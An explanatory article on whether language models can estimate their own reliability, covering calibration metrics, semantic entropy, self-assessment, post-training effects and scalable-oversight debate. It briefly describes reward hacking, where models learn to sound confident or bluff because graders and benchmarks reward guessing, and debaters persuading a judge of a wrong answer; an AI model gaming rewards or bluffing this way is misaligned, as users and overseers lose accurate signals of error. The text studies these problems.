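# Whether AI models can be trained to recognise doubt, and whether debate between them gives reliable answers

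## What doubt, calibration and debate mean for language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones, so someone reading a single answer has little to help them tell which it is. Calibration and debate are two approaches to this problem. Calibration training aims to make a model attach to each answer a sound estimate of its chance of being right, which is not quite what the probabilities a language model already computes represent. In debate, two models argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that each will point out mistakes the judge would otherwise miss.

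### Why a probable sentence need not be true

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.9, with all the other tokens sharing the remaining 0.1. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of the picked tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

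$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer.

The probability a language model gives an answer depends partly on the answer's length and wording, so it can't be read as the chance that the answer is right. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.35, and fifty have about 0.005, whether or not the claim is true. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this doesn't correct for wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model naming the capital of France, which might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These all make the same claim, but the probability is split between them. Such a split can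 even change which answer the model prefers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses the question of which North American country has the most people. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "U.S. of A." a lower one than "Canada" because people rarely write "U.S. of A.".

A deeper problem is that a model learns its probabilities from text that people wrote, so they track what people are likely to write, and a popular misconception can be more probable than its correction. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is talking about the vaccine, whereas a token probability is about a string of words. This difference matters less in multiple-choice tests, where a single letter stands for the whole answer and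 its probability can serve as a rough estimate of the chance that the answer is right.

For a language model, "doubt" means a signal of likely error that a person or a program can use. It does not imply feeling. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls the underlying ability metacognition, psychologists' term for the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. The signal is useful because a program that receives it can look up evidence, ask the user a clarifying question, call a tool or withhold the answer (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*). A model that hedges on every reply provides no such signal, because the hedge appears whether the answer is right or wrong.

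### One hundred questions

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns, or reports assigning, to its answer being right. Two models might each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A reports 60% confidence in every answer. Model B reports 90% confidence in 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% confidence in the other 50, of which 15 are right.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only Model B's confidence levels show the user which answers to check. Model A's user knows that about 40 answers are wrong, but not which ones.

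Model A lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Model A produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, while Model B scores 0.81.

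The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average, over all the answers, of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Model A's 60 right answers score 0.16 each and its 40 wrong ones 0.36 each, which averages to 0.24. Model B's average is 0.15. As Lin and colleagues note, even a perfectly calibrated model can score above zero. Calibrated answers at confidence $p$ score $p(1-p)$ on average, which is 0.24 at 60%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.21 at 30%. A calibrated model can lower its score only by moving its confidences towards 0 and 100% while staying calibrated, which requires it to get better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

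Model C gives the same answers as Model B but assigns 99% confidence where B assigns 90%, and 70% where B assigns 30%. The answers are still ranked in the same order, so C's discrimination is the same, but its confidence is far too high. Researchers usually report this fault as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

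| | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% on all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 90% on 50, 30% on 50 | 45 + 15 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Model C | 99% on 50, 70% on 50 | 45 + 15 | 0.245 | 0.81 | 0.234 |

Model A gets a perfect ECE by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, which any model could do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn about this in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They also consider discrimination less useful than calibration once a model is deployed, because users should be able to rely on a stated confidence of 70% meaning a 70% chance of being right. That seems right for someone deciding whether to act on an answer, but ranking answers by confidence matters more to someone deciding which ones to check, and the badly overconfident Model C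 would help them more than the perfectly calibrated Model A.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". If Model B abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, it answers 50 questions and gets 45 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 90%, but it withholds 15 answers that would have been right. With any confidence threshold, Model A would answer either every question or none.

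Something close to Model A exists in practice. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test of six frontier models on attributing texts to authors by age. In five of them, stated confidence either did not help identify the right answers or tended to be higher for wrong ones. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so the figure mostly reflected which model had produced it. One narrow, odd task is weak evidence about models in general, but it shows that a current model can give a confidence figure that does not indicate how likely its answer is to be right.

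### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

Low confidence can have two different causes, one of which is missing knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nobody can infer a birthday from other facts, so a model that has not learned it in training can only guess. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, and more training data or a search can remove it.

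The question "Who won the final?" is uncertain in another way. It has no single right answer until the user says which final they mean, however much the model knows about sport. Uncertainty that lies in the question itself is called aleatoric. The standard measures don't distinguish it from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, although the two call for different responses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend looking things up or training further when knowledge is missing, and abstaining when the question is ambiguous. If the user can reply, asking what they meant is surely better than abstaining.

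### Three places to look for confidence

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups methods for estimating a model's confidence by whether they use the model's probabilities, agreement among its repeated answers, or its own statement of confidence.

The probabilities have the difficulties already described, and companies that sell access to a model do not always reveal them. Measuring agreement avoids both problems. A tester asks the model the same question several times, with tokens picked at random, and counts how often the same answer comes back. The three birthdays would correctly fail this test. A person or program has to decide that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary, relies on this kind of grouping. Stated confidence is the simplest measure to obtain, since the model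 writes "90%" or "fairly sure" next to its answer. It is also the only one of the three that an ordinary user normally sees.

Different measures of a model's confidence can contradict one another, and whether they do can depend on how they are taken. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for five open models on four sets of questions, 20 settings in all. It held each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when its probability was read. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 settings, this change alone reversed which measure looked better, and this was true for both calibration error and AUROC. A claim that a model's confidence is well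 calibrated therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used and, for token probabilities, what text came before the answer.

Agreement between a model's answers can also mislead, because the model can repeat the same mistake. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to which chat models had given a probability of at least 0.95, then drew ten new answers to each question. In 68.4% of cases, the models kept giving the same invented name.

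### What training does to the probabilities

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is very large when the model is nearly certain of a wrong one. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but is not yet an assistant.

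That penalty is probably why base models tend to be calibrated. If a model puts 70% on its favoured answers to a certain kind of question but they are right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would lower the penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement, at least when the model can predict its own likely answer before giving it. They have proved some steps of the full argument only in weaker versions, but the experiments fit it well. Base models of very different sizes were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence and answers with the same meaning were counted as one.

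Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The model usually learns first to imitate good example answers, then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it produces answers and an algorithm adjusts it to make those with higher rewards more likely. In RL from human feedback, people compare answers, and the reward reflects which ones they prefer. In RL with checkable answers, a program sets the reward by comparing the result of a sum with the known solution, or by running code against tests. In RL with a model as judge, another language model grades the answers. This is cheaper than paying people and works for questions that no program can check, but the judge's mistakes make the reward wrong too. All three kinds of RL are prone to reward hacking, in which the model earns reward by exploiting errors in how answers are scored instead of answering better. For example, if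 graders give higher marks to answers that sound confident, the model will learn to sound confident.

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to keep its probabilities calibrated, even if the grader is honest. On a kind of question where answer X is right 60% of the time and answer Y 40%, a calibrated model that gives X and Y in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 per question. A model that always gives X gets 0.60. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of X towards 1, although X is still right only 60% of the time.

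The measurements mostly agree with this. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before RL and noticeably less so after. Huang and colleagues compared five open base models of modest size with their chat versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of 0.95 or more became 10 to 35 times as common; for Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. A control experiment in the same paper shows that some of the rise comes from the chat format in which the chat versions receive their questions, as Kim and Kang's results would suggest. Much of the rise remained when Huang and colleagues removed the format.

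The finding that base models are well calibrated and chat models are not holds less well in mathematics. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematical problems for every base model it covers. It found that all of them were overconfident and that RL on checkable answers made the problem worse. A possible explanation is that models usually reason step by step in mathematics, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models lose their calibration when they do this before answering. There is little evidence on the newest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

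### Checking answers by argument

Even a well-calibrated confidence score gives only the probability that an answer is wrong. Someone still has to check the answer, and the person in charge may not be able to. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) mentions two systems whose behaviour may be too complex for a human to assess, one working on computer security and the other coordinating a large set of industrial robots. Methods that let a weaker supervisor judge and train a more capable system are called scalable oversight. Some use a critic, a model that assesses or attacks another model's proposed answer.

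In judged debate, which OpenAI proposed on its page, two models argue for different answers and a judge, human or model, decides which is right. The judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, only to recognise a weak step in one debater's case once the other has pointed it out. Experimenters usually compare judged debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. That answer may well be wrong, so the comparison shows how much of the judge's success comes from hearing an opponent and how much from hearing an expert at all.

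In a group discussion, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, perhaps for several rounds. The final answer is whatever they agree on or most of them favour. Unlike a judged debate, a group discussion has no judge, and no model has the job of opposing another. Much of the literature calls this "multi-agent debate", and the shared name causes confusion because the two procedures fail in different ways. A judged debate fails when the better arguer has the worse case and persuades the judge, while a group discussion fails when the models share a mistake, or when one that had the right answer gives it up to agree with the rest. Results for group discussion, good or bad, are therefore not evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise strong debaters.

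When a user has more answers than time to check them, a model's confidence can help the user choose which ones to check, and debate is a way of checking them. Suppose the user in the 100-question example has time for 50 debates. Using them on the answers to which Model B gave 30% confidence would cover 35 of its 40 errors. With Model A, the user has to choose answers at random, so 50 debates would cover about 20 errors. The five errors that Model B made at 90% confidence would not be debated, so improving debate would not catch them.

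## Measuring doubt from repeated answers and self-assessment

In the 100-question example, the user could tell from Model B's confidence figures which answers to check. Getting such figures from a real model means either asking it the same question many times and comparing the answers, or having it assess its own answer. Both methods did better than chance in tests, but neither gives a figure that a user can rely on for every kind of question.

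### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) set out to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. In one of their examples, a model was asked the same question repeatedly about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. It sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, so a user who asked only once would not see that the answer varied.

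The first step is to ask the model the same question ten times. The answers may differ in wording, meaning or both.

Another language model then sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The model compares them as replies to the question, because a one-word answer implies nothing on its own. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

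The semantic entropy is then

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the answers that fall into group $k$. Suppose seven of the ten answers date the opening of a bridge to 1932, two to 1934 and one to 1929. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers gave 1932, it would be 0, and ten different years would give ln 10, or about 2.30. An entropy computed over exact wordings would also come to 2.30 if the model wrote 1932 in ten different ways. Sorting by meaning removes this false alarm.

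Counting answers in this way requires only the model's output. *HalluScan* (2026) also does this in its comparison of detection methods. Farquhar and colleagues' main version instead weights each answer by its token probabilities, corrected for length, and performed about as well as counting.

Entropy describes the whole spread of answers, not the probability that a particular answer is right. A five-five split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 of the seven-two-one split, even though its most common answer has only half the samples instead of 70%. Researchers therefore use entropy to rank questions by risk and test it by AUROC. Anyone training a model to state a confidence from these scores would first have to convert them into calibrated probabilities.

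The original tests used six open models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. The models had to answer without reference passages, because they made too few mistakes to study when they had them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity averaged 0.687, and it did worse on kinds of question missing from its training data. All six models are out of date, so the scores may not carry over to current ones. The gain from grouping answers by meaning is more likely to carry over, since a newer model can still word one answer in many ways.

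Longer texts need an extra step, because a model rewriting a sentence of a biography may switch from the person's career to their family, which changes the topic but doesn't indicate doubt. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write about 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else about them online, then split the results into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers scored the claim by the average entropy of the answers. These scores identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

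The sorting sometimes goes wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The sorting put these two forms in separate groups, which made a correct answer look like a confabulation.

A much more serious limit is that the method scores an error as certainty if the model makes it every time. Ten samples that agree on a false answer have an entropy of 0, as do ten that agree on a true one. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Such mistakes can occur when a model has learned a common misconception from its training text or reasons wrongly in the same way each time. The method would also miss most of the invented names that Huang and colleagues' chat models kept repeating.

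Ten samples can agree even if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it does so 10% of the time, the chance that all ten samples miss that answer is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) discusses the probability of answers that haven't been sampled. Taking more samples would reduce this probability, but each one requires another run of the model.

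### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried a more direct method on four base models built at Anthropic, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

The first test used multiple-choice questions. When the prompt labelled the options with letters and the model had to answer with one, the largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

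Open questions have no lettered options, so Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, then gave it a new prompt with the question and that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true" is called P(True). This avoids the problem of wording because one short token stands for the whole claim, as it does with lettered options.

The tasks were trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than the models' answers in general. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but less so without them. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination, which suggests that they taught the models how to use the scale more than how to spot errors. The models also tended to find their own answers plausible, which made those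 answers harder for them to judge than answers from elsewhere.

The model judged an answer significantly better when it was first shown several of its other answers. This lets it use disagreement among its answers, which is the same evidence that semantic entropy uses. Farquhar and colleagues included this version of P(True) in their comparison, with up to 20 worked examples, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.698 against 0.790 for semantic entropy. The models were shown all their answers but still used the disagreement less well than a simple formula did. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, though, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive in very capable models. In the biography test, it was already slightly ahead of semantic entropy once the riskiest 20% of claims were removed.

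P(True) can be measured only when there is an answer to assess. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They sampled many answers to each training question and measured the share that were right. If six answers out of ten were right, the correct P(IK) for that question was 0.6. They added a small classifier to the model and trained it to predict these values. If P(IK) is low, a program could send the question to a search engine before the model writes an answer.

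This worked well on questions like those in training. A classifier trained only on trivia could still separate the mathematics, story and programming questions that the model could answer from those it could not, but its probabilities on these new tasks were poorly calibrated. A rule such as "answer only if P(IK) is above 70%", tuned on trivia, could therefore let through far too many programming errors or block far too many good answers.

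P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a document relevant to a trivia question or a correct hint for a mathematical problem, and it changed appropriately when hints were misleading. The training questions had never included such information.

The classifier may have learned only which questions are hard in general, rather than what the model itself knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but general difficulty may still account for much of the result.

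### Calibration before and after post-training

Most of these results come from base models, but people mostly use post-trained ones. The GPT-4 charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint plot the probability the model gave to an answer against how often that answer was right. After post-training, the points lie clearly off the diagonal that marks perfect calibration.

The damage may be partly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly calibrated after RL from human feedback, but that adjusting the temperature made them fairly well calibrated again on several tests. Temperature is a single number that flattens or sharpens all the probabilities. For example, if a model gives 99% to one of two options, the odds are 99 to 1. A temperature of 2 replaces those odds with their square root, about 10 to 1, which lowers the probability to 91%.

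The adjustment keeps the options in the same order, so it can only correct confidence that is consistently too high. Its success suggests that RL had exaggerated these models' confidence without destroying the information in it. If a model held a misconception with 99% confidence, the adjustment would lower that to 91%, which is still far too high. Someone also has to choose the temperature using questions with known answers, and the trouble Kadavath and colleagues had with new tasks is a reason to doubt that one temperature would suit every task.

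### A signal for "can't answer" inside Claude

Post-training often encourages guessing, but it can also teach a model to decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others.

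One test used the name Michael Batkin, which belongs to no known athlete. When Claude only had to complete the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin played, it replied that it could find no record of him. In the second case, features for sports pushed Claude towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something, a finding Anthropic called counter-intuitive.

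Claude can answer only if something switches this signal off. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers became active and suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude answered "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin case, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one instance chess. Weakening these features in the Jordan case sometimes led it to reply with words such as "Hypothetical".

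A familiar name can switch the signal off even when Claude lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them far enough, Claude declined to answer. It had also declined when asked about Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, whose name was less familiar to it. In these cases the signal depended on the name's familiarity, which is a useful but imperfect guide to whether the model has the fact.

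Lindsey and colleagues' tracing gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. They also had to change the features by large amounts to get an effect. Under their account, strengthening the "unknown name" features should have made Claude decline the Jordan question, but it did not. The mechanism they found is therefore probably part of a larger one, and they found it in a single model, which Anthropic has since replaced many times.

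### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation that semantic entropy requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical estimator that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes semantic entropy probes, which avoid repeated sampling. A probe is a simple formula, fitted in advance, that predicts the entropy from the model's internal activity in a single run, but it loses about 10% in precision. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tokens, rather than whole answers, by meaning. Across six open models, grouping tokens by their internal representations raised the method's scores by 0.02 to 0.05 on Google search questions, but by less than 0.01 on trivia.

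Other methods reword the question as well as repeating it, on the grounds that an answer that changes with the phrasing deserves less trust. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) tries to ground such checks in probability theory.

The main version of semantic entropy relies on the model's token probabilities, but Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) of the University of Miami argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* that these probabilities can be unstable. They sample several answers, compute the probability $p$ of each, and estimate how much a small disturbance would change it. To do this, they use mathematics from quantum mechanics, treating the distribution of the probabilities like the wave function of a physical system and calculating how far it shifts when disturbed. The calculation runs on an ordinary workstation and doesn't need a quantum computer.

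They then replace $p$ with an adjusted value $p^*$:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{\hat p}\left\{-\log\left(\hat p^2 + (1-\hat p)^2\right) - \frac{\lambda}{U}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p)\right\}$$

Here $U$ is the estimated instability. The first term is largest when $\hat p$ is 0.5, so it pulls the probability towards that value. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probability has moved from the old one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. The penalty weakens as $U$ grows, so an unstable probability can move far towards 0.5 while a stable one stays close to its old value.

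Vipulanandan and colleagues group the answers by meaning, then use a different entropy, $-\ln \sum_k p_k^2$, which gives more weight to the largest group. If the shares $p_k$ come from counting answers, the seven-two-one split scores 0.62 and the five-five split 0.69. This order is the reverse of the one the usual formula gives, and it fits better with the seven-two-one split having a clear favourite.

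Vipulanandan and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier methods in 116 experiments on four sets of questions and eight models. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold for the much larger systems that companies now sell. The adjustment also does not remove the main limit of semantic entropy. If every answer falls into one group, that group's share is 1 and the entropy is 0, however much the adjustment changes the individual probabilities.

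A model's probabilities may not match what the evidence supports, even when they are measured over meanings rather than exact words. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested this on artificial problems for which the correct probability was known. After calibration, probabilities computed over meanings recovered the correct values on new problems of the same design, but the raw uncertainty over words did not. Rephrasing the evidence made little difference, but reordering it changed the result, which shouldn't happen if the probabilities reflected only the evidence.

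Semantic entropy also cannot separate missing knowledge from an unclear question, since both make the answers vary. Researchers at the university POSTECH have tried to separate the two, according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026) in *챗GPT는 왜 자신 있게 틀릴까···포스텍, AI 불확실성 진단 기술 개발*. They gave models a few examples of a task and extracted a compact summary of what the models had learned from their internal activity. They used this summary to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately, and checked the estimates in tests where they could vary the ambiguity of the data and the model's lack of knowledge independently. They report consistent results for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

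Uncertainty can also come from a model's parameters, because slightly different training would have produced slightly different values. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) reports a method by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling for estimating how this uncertainty affects some of a network's predictions. Nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's false answers.

### Do Rice's and Gödel's theorems forbid it?

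Some critics think AI models cannot, even in principle, assess their own reliability. The commentator Eric Holloway argues this in Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Know When It Shouldn’t Be Trusted?*, a response to a 2020 news story about neural networks that report their own certainty. He takes Rice's theorem to mean that computers cannot, in general, determine any non-trivial property of themselves, including trustworthiness, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to mean that they cannot prove their own proofs reliable.

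Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, such as "outputs 0 for every input". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. To see why, suppose a procedure could do this for "outputs 0 for every input". For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then outputs 0. The new program has the property exactly when P finishes. The procedure could therefore tell whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

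Estimating confidence is far easier, because the estimate concerns one model instead of every possible program. It can also be wrong in individual cases, as long as the stated confidence about matches how often the model is right. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 questions at random from a large collection and the model gets 700 right. The tester can then use ordinary statistics to estimate, with 95% confidence, that the model's accuracy on the whole collection is roughly 67% to 73%. This doesn't require analysing the program, and the model can print the figure next to its answers. The same kind of test can check whether the answers the model gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

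Gödel's theorem is less relevant. It implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A model that reports 70% confidence isn't proving anything, and its past record can support the figure. Jonathan Bartlett, the other commentator in the same article, describes the network in the news story as giving a statistical estimate, which was lower for inputs unlike its training data.

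Holloway's remaining objection is that an attacker can alter an input slightly so that a network gives a badly wrong answer with complete certainty. This objection doesn't rely on a theorem and is harder to answer. In a well-known demonstration, a small change to a picture of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon with high confidence. The estimate from 1,000 questions holds only for questions drawn in the same way, and an attacker will choose others. An ordinary user may also ask a new kind of question, and the P(IK) figures were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

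## Why tests that give no credit for "I don't know" teach guessing

Repeated sampling and self-assessment can often identify unreliable answers, so a model could decline the questions it is likely to get wrong. Many models still answer most of them. The explanation from Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, is that pretraining leaves a model that makes up some facts, and the tests developers then use to compare models give higher scores to those that keep guessing.

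### Why base models make up birthdays

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a text with what looks like an easier job, deciding whether a given text is valid. They imagine a test in which half the texts come from truthful writing and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, the model accepts a text when its probability is above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. Its error rate as a writer then satisfies

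$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the "is it valid" test that the model misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of valid texts. $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of truthful writing those texts make up.

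The proof treats accepted errors and rejected valid texts separately. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so accepted errors are at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the test. If the valid texts the model rejects make up 30% of truthful writing, then when $\delta$ is small, rejected texts also make up about 30% of the model's writing. Valid texts can account for very little of that 30%, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest must be errors.

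Suppose a model has to give a stranger's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It therefore misjudges the valid half of the test, a misclassification rate of 0.5. This gives a lower bound on the model's error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, and its actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 0.997.

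The bound assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible texts. It is informative only if there are far more ways to be wrong than right and $\delta$ is small. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small for much the same reason that it tends to leave base models calibrated.

To apply this to a real body of text, one needs to know how many facts are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be one the sample does not contain. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. For facts of this kind, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

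$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\min_c |E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and $\delta = 0$, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no useful minimum. The result also requires that each answer be random and independent of the others, that each answer have only one written form, and that new questions come from the same distribution as the training examples.

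Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a base model writes it about as often as people do in the same kind of text. People who write obituaries know the date of birth, so a model continuing an obituary will supply a date even if the person never appeared in its training text.

The singleton rate explains some errors much better than others. It is close to zero for most countries' capitals, which models rarely get wrong. It should also be low for references to books and articles, since publications usually appear in several places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, suggests that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That explanation is plausible,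 but it does not follow from the bound.

False answers are still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never errs, but its $\delta$ is large because it doesn't write the way people do. "Calibration" here means how closely a model's text matches human text, which $\delta$ measures. A model can match human text poorly and still state confidence figures that agree with how often it is right.

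### Scoring that makes guessing free

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact, as it partly did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. But most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above 0. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will state more than 990 false dates and still earn two or three points, while a model that admits it doesn't know them will earn none.

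Kalai and colleagues checked ten tests that feature on popular leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Their tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to software repair. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Language models also grade three of the nine, and can sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

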